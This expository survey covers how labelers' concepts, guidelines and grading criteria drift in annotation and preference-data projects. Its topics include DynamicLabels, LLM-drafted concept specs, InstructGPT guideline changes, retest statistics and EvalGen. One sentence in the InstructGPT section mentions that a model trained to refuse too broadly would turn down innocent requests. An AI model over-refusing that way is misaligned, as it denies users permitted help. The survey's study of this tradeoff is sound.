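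In the 16-person test, each practitioner drafted one label set for natural scenes and one for event fliers, each from 50 images. For each label set, 34 crowdworkers then labeled 200 images, with five workers per image. Each practitioner revised one set with DynamicLabels and the other with a basic system that showed only the workers' labels and the majority choice. DynamicLabels also showed the labels workers had invented, counted the images with no label or conflicting labels, and previewed how a change to the set would affect those counts.

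Thirteen of the 16 participants preferred DynamicLabels for making decisions. When participants used it to add or revise labels, they drew on workers' suggestions for 35% of the changes to scene labels and 29% of the changes to flier labels. Revising the scene labels took about as long with either system, but revising the flier labels took an average of 32.4 minutes with DynamicLabels and 17.4 minutes with the basic system. The number of labels did not differ significantly between the systems.

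Some revisions show a practitioner's concept becoming more exact. One practitioner had defined the label "nature" for fliers whose main topic was nature, and found that workers were applying it to yoga fliers. The new definition named plants and forests. The practitioner had probably never meant to include yoga, but had no reason to exclude it until the workers read the definition differently.

Fewer conflicts do not necessarily mean a better label set, because the surest way to reduce conflicts is to merge labels. A set with the single label "picture" would cover everything and have no conflicts. Ten of the 16 practitioners tried to reduce the number of conflicts, and practitioners merged labels in 9 of 16 sessions with DynamicLabels, compared with 4 of 16 with the basic system. Some merges were no doubt improvements, but the study did not test the quality of the finished label sets or train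 models on them.

Many of the conflicts were also probably mistakes. On the fliers, the workers' labels were only 73% accurate under DynamicLabels, even though the researchers accepted any label that reasonably described the image. If errors were independent, 79% of the fliers would have at least one wrong label from five workers (1 − 0.73⁵). The true figure was likely lower, because errors tend to cluster on hard images. Still, a practitioner who rewrote the guideline after every conflict would often be responding to a careless mistake.

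### Definitions drafted by a language model

A language model can also write the first draft of the guidelines, before any labeling starts. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* for two contested concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. They wanted definitions explicit enough to guide a test of an AI system, for example as instructions to a language model that grades outputs.

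A "concept spec" is a format that breaks a concept into patterns with slots to fill. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric covers text that refers to a target group and expresses hate toward it. The target group slot has values such as religion or disability, and the hateful expression slot has values such as a slur or a negative stereotype. Each value is supposed to have its own definition, so a reader who objects to part of the concept can point to the exact line.

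They built two systems on OpenAI's o3 model. The direct system gives the model the format and a list of quality criteria, and asks for a spec. The multi-agent system first gathers literature, then has the model play a panel of experts who propose cases over several rounds, and finally drafts and criticizes the spec repeatedly. For comparison, the researchers also converted an existing paper's account of each concept into the same format. Two experts, one per concept, spent about 15 hours each scoring the results from 1 to 5:

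| | Hate: direct | Hate: multi-agent | Hate: from paper | Empathy: direct | Empathy: multi-agent | Empathy: from paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of applying to text | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Fineness of distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The versions converted from papers are a weak baseline, because nobody wrote those papers for this format, and Agarwal and colleagues warn against treating them as a gold standard. The low clarity scores are more informative, because they reflect gaps that labelers fill with private rules. In one spec, "gender" covered women, men and non-binary people, while "gender identity" covered transgender, non-binary and gender-diverse people. Both values would fit a text about non-binary people, so a labeler might choose one now and the other a week later. Another value had a circular definition, which described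 race and ethnicity as references to groups by race and ethnicity.

The multi-agent system's specifications were no better overall, but it left a record of reports and discussions that people could inspect. That record wasn't always reliable, and for digital empathy the expert rated the traceability of decisions and sources 2 out of 5.

The researchers also measured how well one spec preserves the distinctions in another. They labeled the same texts under both specs and trained a simple model to predict each label in the second from the labels in the first. Each label's score is 1 − *CE*/*H*, where *H* is the label's entropy, or the uncertainty about whether it applies to a text, and *CE* is the model's average prediction loss. For example, a label that applies to half the texts has an entropy of 1 bit, so if the model's loss is 0.6 bits, the score is 0.4. A score of 1 means the first spec's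 labels predict the label perfectly, and 0 means they don't help predict it.

The two specs that o3 drafted for hate-based rhetoric scored 0.39 in one direction and 0.51 in the other. For digital empathy, the scores were 0.32 and 0.28. A more flexible predictor might have found more overlap, but o3 still gave substantially different definitions of the same concept when asked twice. Replacing one such definition with another changes the policy, even if the concept's name stays the same.

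Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether people label more consistently with these specs. Both experts co-wrote the paper, though they took no part in producing the specs. The researchers claim only that teams often skip the definition altogether and that a flawed draft at least gives them something to correct. But a longer definition may not help labelers much if Berlin and Swanda are right about the limits of working memory.

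### Changed instructions in language-model projects

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, is the best-known early account of training a language model with human feedback. It introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to its appendix, the instructions to labelers changed during the project as the researchers gave labelers feedback, changed the extra information recorded about each response, and better understood what they wanted to measure. They also amended instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent.

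One deliberate difference was that labelers put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Suppose a user asks how to remove a wine stain. Response A gives detailed steps, one of which relies on a false claim about bleach, and response B is short and correct. A labeler could properly prefer A under the training instructions and B under the evaluation instructions. In a retest that didn't account for the change in instructions, this would count as a contradiction, even though the labeler had followed the instructions both times.

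Ouyang and colleagues were looking into ways to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in training as well for some requests, particularly by having the model refuse them. They didn't do this across the board because the right level of caution depends on the application, and a model that learned to refuse too broadly would turn down innocent requests. The two rankings therefore served different purposes, and neither was a mistake in itself. Problems could arise if somebody later pools the two sets of judgments as examples of one idea of a better response.

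Search labelers now also judge text that a language model wrote. In September 2025, Google added guideline examples for AI Overviews, its machine-written summaries at the top of search results. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025), these examples seem to mirror older ones for other kinds of answer box. That suggests Google was extending an existing rule to a new kind of item.

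A Google spokesperson told Search Engine Land that a revision of the company's guidelines for search quality raters did not change the rating guidance (*Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*, 2025). But the revision did update the definitions of "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which are subjects where inaccurate content could do significant harm. If the new wording moves a page into or out of that category, the page's proper rating may change even though the guidance for each category stays the same. Google's change log lists the new definitions but does not mention redoing old ratings, so it is unclear from the log whether Google considered those ratings still valid or simply kept them.

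### A new policy or a change of mind

A labeler who follows a revised instruction may not have changed their own concept of the category, so their new labels are not evidence of concept evolution. The project's owner may well have changed theirs, as the InstructGPT researchers did when they came to understand better what they wanted to measure. Once the owner writes the new view into the instructions, everyone else has to follow it. In a table that records only items and labels, the result can look the same as one labeler's change of mind.

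The pattern of label changes can help distinguish the effect of a new guideline from a private shift in one labeler's idea of the category. Suppose 20 people are labeling cats, and on Monday a new guideline excludes lions. If the guideline works, most of the 20 stop labeling lions Cat within a few days, and their labels for cartoons stay the same. If only one labeler stops labeling lions Cat, and no new version has appeared, a private shift is more likely. Seeing either pattern requires a record of who gave each label, when, and which version of the guideline they had most recently read. If half the labelers read Monday's guideline a week late, relying on its publication date would make their continued use of the old rule look like a private shift.

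Published change logs are usually too coarse to show which version of the guidelines a labeler used. Google's covers only two years and sums up many edits as minor changes. It dates one revision to February 2024, while Search Engine Land dates it to March 5, so a rating from late February could have been made under either version. The public text may also differ from the one labelers use. When Google first released its guidelines, the public version had 43 pages, while the latest internal one had 161, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Gutted Its Search Quality Rating Guidelines For Public Release*. In 2015, Google said it would not update the public document with every change. Google may keep better records internally, but outsiders who study the ratings would need the full text of every version.

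The record should also include answers to labelers' questions. If a supervisor tells six people in a chat that statues don't count, those six have a new rule and the other 14 don't. Without the message, the six would seem to have changed their minds together. A short note explaining each unclear label would also help. If two labelers choose Not Cat on the same afternoon, "not a pet" suggests that one was applying a rule about pets, and "new rule on big cats" suggests that the other was following the revised guidelines.

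Where such records are missing, a project can still estimate the effect of a revision with an experiment. The original labelers relabel a random set of old items, with half the labelers using the old guideline and half using the new one. Labels will change in both groups, because people contradict themselves even under constant instructions, so the effect of the revision is the difference between the groups. If 18% of labels change under the old guideline and 25% under the new one, the revision accounts for about 7 points. Reliably detecting that difference would take roughly 540 items in each group, or more if the changes cluster by labeler. It would take far fewer if the project picked items that the revised passages cover. The project has to run the experiment before it sends the revision to everybody, because the group using the old guideline should not have read the new one.

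## Contradiction and disagreement in preference datasets

Preference datasets contain many conflicting choices, and the choices alone don't show why they conflict. In one example from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Labelers disagreed over whether a 356-word discussion or a 53-word answer was the better response.

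### Where conflicts come from

Labelers may have lasting differences in taste, such as when one always wants the reasoning and another always wants a quick answer. To identify these differences, researchers need to know who made each choice and to have many choices from each person, including some where the person judged the same comparison more than once.

A labeler's own standard may also change. Someone who rewarded detail at first may come to see it as padding after reading a hundred long answers. This is concept evolution in the labeler's idea of a better response. Researchers can test for it directly by showing the same person the same pairs again later, with the earlier choices hidden. If the standard changed, the reversals should follow a pattern, such as a move from long answers to short ones.

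A new guideline to prefer shorter responses would produce the same reversals, so the project also needs to record which instructions each labeler had read.

Temporary states such as fatigue are a fourth cause. Late in a shift, a labeler may choose the 53-word answer because it is quicker to read. Time stamps show how long the labeler had been working, and repeating the comparison after a rest helps to distinguish fatigue from a changed standard.

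Finally, the labeler may find the two answers nearly equal, so the choice between them is close to random. Letting labelers call a tie or mark a preference as slight helps identify these pairs. If a labeler judges such a pair repeatedly, the choice should vary between the two answers with no trend over time.

### One percentage, several explanations

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that response A is preferred to response B as σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where *r*_A and *r*_B are their reward scores and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). If A wins a share *p* of its comparisons with B, then *r*_A − *r*_B = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

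Let A be the long answer about necklaces and B the short one. Suppose labelers choose A 80% of the time under a standard that rewards detail, and 30% of the time under one that rewards brevity. The score gaps between A and B are then 1.39 and −0.85. If half the choices in the dataset come from each standard, A wins 55% of them, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.20. That gap would fit labelers who can barely tell the answers apart, but the labelers in this example have a clear preference under either standard.

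Reinforcement learning can then turn this small lead into a large one. At the ideal optimum, training multiplies the odds that the language model writes A rather than B by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, for example, a gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds by about 7. If labelers had used only the brevity standard, training would instead divide the odds by nearly 4,800. Even if every labeler had switched to brevity halfway through the job, the developer would still get a model that leans toward the long answer.

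The pooled figure of 55% could come from several kinds of labelers. A retest can tell them apart, as in this invented example where each person judges the pair once in each half of the job:

| Labelers | Choose A, first half | Choose A, second half | Make the same choice twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All find the answers nearly tied | 55% | 55% | 51% |
| Half always favor detail, half brevity | 55% | 55% | 63% |
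| All switch from detail to brevity | 80% | 30% | 38% |

A person with a fixed chance *p* of choosing A repeats their choice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)² if the two choices are independent, and this is never below 50%. The labelers who switched repeat their choice with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 38%. A repeat rate well below half is therefore strong evidence that something changed between the two occasions. A project that averages over all pairs would miss this change, since a new view about length affects only pairs that differ in length.

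### Asking the same person again

Few studies retest preference pairs directly, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. For questions from their own ChatGPT histories, participants compared an answer that used stored information about them with one that didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They chose the same answer in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had first marked their preference as strong, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had marked it as slight.

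Near ties could explain much of this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would repeat slight preferences at the observed rate if they chose their favored answer 71% of the time (a score gap of 0.88), and strong preferences at the observed rate if they chose it 85% of the time (a gap of 1.70). Contradictions at these rates can occur without anyone's standard changing. However, the sample is small, so the difference between slight and strong preferences could be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, so some of the 24 mismatches may not be reversals. The direction of the mismatches would help to reveal a changed standard, for example if most had moved away from the personalized answer.

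The researchers kept only the strong preferences for their reward model, which predicted 72.8% of the choices of people it had not seen in training. If people choose their favored answer 85% of the time, even a perfect predictor of their tastes would match only 85% of recorded choices. The model would then be about 12 percentage points below the highest achievable accuracy, rather than 27.

Labeling dates can supplement repeated items as evidence of drift. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether examples of a rhetorical device in research papers were annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, one gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The second labeler's share of "annoying" labels on recent papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the next, labeled on a different day, but stayed flat within each batch. Gradual fatigue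 should have raised the share within batches too, so the jump looks more like the labeler returned with a lower threshold, perhaps because the researchers had analyzed the first batch in the meantime. The repeats can't confirm this, since only two of this labeler's labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it.

Labelers can also disagree with one another even when each is consistent over time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labelers rated how similar two responses were. Their ratings were highly stable when they saw a pair again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. But they agreed much less with one another on similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.329. Lasting differences between people would produce this pattern, though judging similarity is not the same as stating a preference.

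### Similar prompts, different scores

Most existing datasets have no planned repeats, so *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched two datasets for cases where the same labeler had scored similar items. In PRISM, people scored language models' responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

A program converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared embeddings by cosine similarity. Two prompts counted as similar at 0.9 or above in PRISM and 0.7 or above in PluriHarms, where no labeler saw the same prompt twice. A similar pair counted as inconsistent if the labeler's scores differed by at least 15 points. The median PRISM labeler was inconsistent on 56.4% of their similar pairs, and the median PluriHarms labeler on 36.7%. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency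 is routine for the typical labeler, not limited to a few unreliable people.

The PRISM figure is weak evidence for this, because the program matched pairs by their prompts, but labelers were scoring the responses. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs that the researchers examined more closely, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the labeler may have given different scores because one response was better.

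The appendix gives another reason for doubt, because the share of PRISM pairs that are inconsistent stays between 54% and 55% as the similarity threshold rises from 0.60 to 1.00. If the inconsistencies came from people contradicting themselves on nearly the same item, loosely related prompts should produce more of them than identical prompts do. The flat rate suggests that most of the inconsistencies come from something other than the prompt, and differences between responses are the obvious candidate.

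The paper's counts are also hard to reconcile. The main table lists 683 similar pairs in PRISM, 19.9% of them inconsistent, while the appendix lists 43,933 pairs at the same threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent. The median of 56.4% probably describes the larger pool. Neither pool shows how often people contradicted themselves on exact repeats. The researchers found 44 exact repeats with conflicting scores, but they selected these for their conflicts, and calculating a rate would also require the number of repeats that people scored alike.

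In PluriHarms, labelers scored the prompts themselves, so differing responses are not a problem. However, the 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of these pairs should get different scores. In one of the four, the first prompt asks for a description of children tormenting a cat, and the second asks for days of abuse with injuries. By the appendix's classification, labelers scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in 27% of the 392 comparisons from these four pairs, or about 106. These make up more than two-fifths of the 240 comparisons counted as inconsistent, even though the labelers ranked the prompts as the researchers thought they should.

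The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent give a better estimate. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of those comparisons and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. One labeler gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. However, the labelers as a group scored the first prompt 15 points higher, so some may have seen a real difference, and a single researcher had decided which pairs were equivalent.

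The 15-point threshold also makes the rates harder to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the labelers' score differences. If these differences follow a normal distribution centered on zero, about 32% of them will be more than one standard deviation from zero, whatever their cause.

### Preferences made up on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues mainly argue that some recorded preferences did not exist before someone asked for them, a claim that doesn't depend on those rates. They draw on Philip Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

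They also cite Paul Slovic's work on constructed preferences, which people assemble from whatever considerations come to mind. In experiments that Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971, people chose one option over another but then gave the rejected option a higher number on a scale. A labeler comparing the necklace answers might think about detail on Monday and brevity on Tuesday. Concept evolution would describe this poorly, because the labeler never held either standard long enough to revise it. Repeating the comparison more times would help distinguish the two, because a changed standard should keep producing the new choice, while a constructed preference should keep varying with what the labeler notices.

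The researchers read the 44 exact repeats from PRISM and sorted them by kind of inconsistency. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including a labeler's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly reply to "Hello". Another 14 were constructed preferences. In one, a labeler gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that a reader could see as balanced or as evasive. Four looked like confusion or inattention, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a response that just repeated the prompt. Only one seemed to be a real but unsettled view.

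These classes are interpretations, as the researchers acknowledge. They treat it as support for the scheme that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes, but generic content was one of the features they used to identify non-attitudes, so the result is partly circular. Context may also explain some of the cases. PRISM's scores are overall judgments made during a conversation, and a labeler who gives "You're welcome!" 100 points after good advice and 50 after bad advice may be scoring the conversation rather than the reply.

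Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent labelers were more lenient. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of labelers scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. If less consistent labelers are in fact more lenient, pooling everyone's scores would bias the result toward leniency. But the study measured inconsistency by how much a labeler's scores varied among different prompts on the same theme, relative to random sets of that labeler's scores. A labeler who gives every self-harm prompt 95 therefore tends to look more consistent than one who carefully spreads them between 40 and 90. Strict labelers may get low inconsistency ratings partly because their scores cluster near the top of the scale.

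### Tired or distressed labelers

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions can bias preference data. They suggest that labelers under prolonged strain, for instance from reading about abuse and suicide, may come to prefer responses that comfort and validate the user immediately and postpone practical advice.

They describe the effect with a simple model. Suppose strain affects a fraction *f* of the choices and raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by δ in each. The pooled chance then rises by *f*δ. If strain affects 20% of choices and adds 15 percentage points to each, a comforting response that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.12 between responses that should score equally. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the gap.

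Shared conditions also make the data less informative than their size suggests. If labelers work in groups of *n* and the correlation between their choices within a group is ρ, the effective number of labelers is the actual number divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 labelers provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. In this model the correlation makes the bias harder to measure but doesn't increase it. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation among people who label preference pairs.

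So far this is a proposal without data from labelers. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people review violent and abusive material. Only one of the paper's five predictions concerns labelers directly, and the other four concern models' outputs. The one about labelers is that their preference for unconditional validation should grow with exposure to distressing content, and testing it requires developers' private records. A planned pilot would compare three versions of one open model on 200 prompts, mainly to check that the proposed measures work. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model's training, so even a positive result could not show that the condition of human labelers was the cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk specify what would count against their hypothesis, such as labels that remain stable over time after controlling for topic, model version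 and guideline.

Other labeling tasks offer some evidence that labels change during long sessions. In *WarBias* (2026), six of the people who reviewed sentences for a benchmark of stereotypes completed 40 or more reviews. All six rejected fewer sentences after their 20th review than before it. If each person were equally likely to change in either direction, all six would change in the same direction about 3% of the time. Either fatigue or a more lenient standard could explain the change.

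*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looks for signs of fatigue in runs of identical labels. Among three people labeling sentiment, the average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the first batch to 1.7–1.9 in later ones. Runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. The paper calls this autopilot, but runs also lengthen when one label becomes more common. With three labels in random order, the average run is 1.5 if they are equally common and 1.8 if their shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. A labeler who had broadened their idea of one category could therefore produce the same increase while paying full attention.

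### How often labelers disagree, and over what

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares how trained in-house labelers and members of the public judged 209 pairs of responses from an older model. Both groups could call a tie. They gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs, or 77% when ties were excluded, and preferred opposite responses in 4.5% of all cases. So in most of their disagreements, one group called a tie and the other preferred one of the responses.

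Zhang and colleagues studied the reasons for disagreement in two larger datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labelers each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Labelers disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers left out pairs on which everyone's preference was slight or tied. Weighted kappa, a version of the statistic that treats near misses as partial agreement, was 0.268 and 0.389. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

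| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude from this that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than mistakes. The causes they list are sensible reasons to prefer one response, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all the disagreements. But we can't tell from reading a disputed pair whether a labeler's taste will last. Someone who picked the short answer in the necklace example may always prefer short answers, or may just have liked that one on the day.

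The amount of disagreement doesn't show how much of it is lasting, either. Suppose four labelers share exactly the same preferences and each chooses the favored response 85% of the time, the rate that fits strong preferences in the three-day retest. At least one of the four would dissent on 48% of pairs, which is more than the 39% in MultiPref, though the two datasets are too different to compare closely. Only repeated judgments by the same people could separate lasting disagreement from the rest.

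### Noise or information

Reward model training usually treats disagreement as noise around one true score, which a majority vote or a large number of labels should recover. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, offers some support for this. The researchers repeatedly split their data into random halves and estimated the overall preferences in each. The two sets of estimates matched almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.975 when the ads had labels and 0.966 when they did not, so the average may be stable even when individual choices vary a great deal.

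A stable average can still describe the labelers poorly. If half of them like detail and half like brevity, the long answer about the necklace will win about 55% of the time in every large random half of the data. The same is true if every labeler switched preferences midway, because each random half mixes early and late choices. Splitting the data by date would reveal the switch, and splitting it by labeler would reveal the two groups.

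Zhang and colleagues take the opposite view, that disagreement is information that standard reward models discard. They trained one model on the labelers' combined helpfulness scores, which ran from 1 to 5. It predicted an average gap between responses of 1.57 points when labelers agreed on the better one, 0.86 when most called a tie, and 1.22 when they disagreed. The gap was larger, at 1.34, for the disputed pairs on which labelers had strong preferences in opposite directions.

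Their alternative predicts a distribution of scores for each response, so a wide spread can signal that people will disagree. It raised the AUROC for telling disputed pairs from agreed ones by 0.16. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random disputed pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

Ghafouri and colleagues object to both sides because averaging can't recover a preference the labeler never had, and a distribution of scores would make answers given without a preference look like a range of values. They do accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. Defenders of the noise view can reply that richer models already allow some labelers or items to be noisier than others. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that extra noise parameters don't distinguish a person with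 no view from one whose view depends on the wording of the question.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, more usefully distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. By that test, disagreements caused by near ties and slips are mostly random. Lasting differences in taste and changes in standards are systematic, because they depend on who made the choice and when. Both look random in a dataset that records neither the person nor the time.

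### Repeats, time stamps and labeler-specific models

The cheapest remedy is to show each labeler some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that repeats make up 5–8% of each labeler's items, and suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They also recommend putting at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and preferably showing the repeat in a different session. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 job.

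Twenty repeats are enough to catch someone who answers at random, but not to measure consistency precisely. A labeler whose true repeat rate is 75% could plausibly score anywhere from 55% to 95%. Detecting a changed standard also requires repeats of pairs that the change would affect. If the labeler has changed their mind about length, for example, the project needs repeats of pairs that differ in length, from both early and late in the job.

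Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest excluding labelers with low consistency or giving their choices less weight. This would be a mistake for the labelers who switched from preferring detail to preferring brevity. They repeat only 38% of their choices on the necklace pair, so they look less consistent than people choosing at random. Excluding them would discard their late choices along with their early ones, even if the developer now wants brevity.

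Time stamps are easy to record and let a project compare labelers' early choices with their late ones. The comparison is fair only if the pairs arrive in random order. If a new model starts supplying the responses halfway through, labelers may choose short answers more often because those answers have improved. Recording the model and guideline version behind each choice helps to rule this out.

A labeler-specific model can then represent different standards separately. One simple form is P(A preferred) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B + *b*·*d*), where *d* is the difference in length between the responses and *b* is the weight that a particular labeler gives to length. Suppose two people have lasting differences, with gaps of 1.39 and −0.85 on the necklace pair. The model can fit both people's choices by learning a shared gap of 0.27, then raising it by 1.12 for the first person and lowering it by 1.12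 for the second.

The same model fails for someone who switched halfway. With a single weight for the whole job, it estimates that this person chooses the long answer 55% of the time, which was never true. The weight also has to change over time, and estimating it takes enough choices from before and after the switch. When individual labelers have made too few, a common solution is partial pooling, which pulls each person's estimate toward the group's average. This works well if the whole group changed together and the model lets that average change over time, but it works badly for one person whose standard changed alone.

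Even if a model fits every labeler, the developer still has to decide which standard to train on. When two labelers have lasting differences, neither is mistaken. If a labeler has changed their mind and is still on the job, the developer can show them their old and new choices together and ask which they stand by.

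## Criteria that change while people grade model outputs

Developers who build products on language models also label data. Suppose a developer prompts a model to list the people and companies mentioned in a tweet. Every edit to the prompt changes the outputs, and rereading hundreds of them each time takes too long. So the developer writes criteria for a good output, grades a sample by hand, and uses those grades to choose automatic graders for the rest. An automatic grader may be a few lines of code, for a criterion such as a word limit, or a second language model told to check something vaguer, such as tone.

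*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool for grading model outputs, and a study in which nine people tried it. Participants changed their criteria as they graded, and the researchers named this criteria drift.

### How EvalGen chooses graders

EvalGen starts with the developer's prompt and a set of outputs. GPT-4 suggests yes-or-no criteria from the prompt. The developer can edit or delete these, add others, and choose whether code or a language model checks each one. Developers who want to see outputs first can grade at least five before getting suggestions.

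GPT-4 then writes one or more candidate graders for each criterion, and EvalGen runs them on the outputs. While this happens, the developer grades whole outputs one at a time with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen assumes that an output with a thumbs-up meets every criterion, so it lowers the ranking of any candidate that fails that output.

EvalGen also chooses which output the developer grades next. It scores how likely each output is to be bad by adding up the pass rates of the candidates that fail it. A candidate that passes 90% of outputs adds 0.9 to the score of each output it fails, while one that fails every output adds nothing. EvalGen alternates between high-scoring and low-scoring outputs so that the developer sees both bad and good ones.

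Finally, EvalGen picks the candidate for each criterion that best matches the developer's grades. It measures the match with two rates. Coverage, *C*, is the share of outputs graded bad that at least one chosen grader fails. The false failure rate, *F*, is the share of outputs graded good that at least one chosen grader fails. Alignment combines them:

2*C*(1 − *F*) / (*C* + 1 − *F*)

If the graders catch 73% of the bad outputs and wrongly fail 39% of the good ones, alignment is 66%. The developer can also set an upper limit on *F*.

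These figures come from a test on 100 product descriptions that two of the researchers had graded. EvalGen chose four graders using the researchers' criteria and 16 of their grades. An automatic system that devised its own criteria chose nine graders and caught only 49% of the bad outputs at the same false failure rate. On 84 summaries of doctor-patient conversations, the two systems tied, each catching only a third of the bad outputs. The test treated the researchers' grades as fixed, so it can't show what happens when a person's standard changes.

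### What nine practitioners did

All nine participants had built products or company systems with language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had extracted up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, with instructions not to extract hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build graders for these outputs while thinking aloud, then had a short interview.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first gave a thumbs-down to any output with an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant wondered whether the ban on hashtags ruled out "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike", or only the # sign, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

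One participant twice gave a thumbs-down to an output they did not consider bad, to match their earlier grades. Such grades hide a change of mind, and they would make the participant's grades more consistent while leading EvalGen to favor graders that apply a standard the participant no longer held.

When asked whether the chosen graders matched their grades, participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8. Drift was only part of the problem, because GPT-4 sometimes interpreted a criterion differently from the participant. In those cases, every candidate grader it wrote had the same misreading, so grading more outputs could not help.

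Shankar and colleagues, writing about criteria drift, claim that people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. They also claim that some criteria depend on the particular outputs a person sees, so nobody can settle all of them in advance, even with a detailed definition drafted by a language model.

The study supports the claim that people form criteria by grading, and a later study had a similar result. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 practitioners refine a language model's scores for items such as essays and résumés. These practitioners also discovered their criteria gradually instead of starting with a full list. Three researchers worked on both studies, so the second is not independent confirmation.

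The claim that criteria depend on the outputs is harder to establish, because the EvalGen study did not compare people who saw different outputs. Someone who relaxes the rule about proper nouns may have adapted to GPT-3.5's habits or realized what the rule was for. A better test would randomly assign people to grade outputs from one of two models, then have everyone grade the same new set. If the two groups applied different criteria to that set, the earlier outputs would be the cause.

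Shankar and colleagues also doubt that criteria would settle with more time. They compare grading to deciding court cases, where new cases keep raising questions that earlier ones left open. That is plausible, but a 40-minute session is too short to confirm it.

### Items that respond to the labeler

Criteria drift resembles concept evolution. In both, labelers meet an unfamiliar item that their rule doesn't cover, such as the tweet about #Nike or the lion at picture 20. They have to make a new decision, which they often don't record, and they leave their earlier labels unchanged.

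The main difference from labeling a fixed dataset is that the outputs can change in response to the developer's judgments. A labeler who decides that lions are not cats will still find lions in the remaining pictures, but a developer who dislikes hashtags can edit the prompt, and the next batch may contain hardly any. The outputs and the standard can then change at the same time, so if the pass rate rises from 60% to 80% after an edit, the model may have improved or the developer may have become more lenient. Regrading some old outputs, mixed into the new batch with their earlier grades hidden, would help to tell which.

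A developer may also relax a criterion to match what the model can do, much as the Wekinator students adjusted their musical goals. If the model rarely meets the criterion "all proper nouns", the developer may change it to "mostly proper nouns". By contrast, people labeling pictures don't relax the definition of a cat just because the pictures contain too few good examples.

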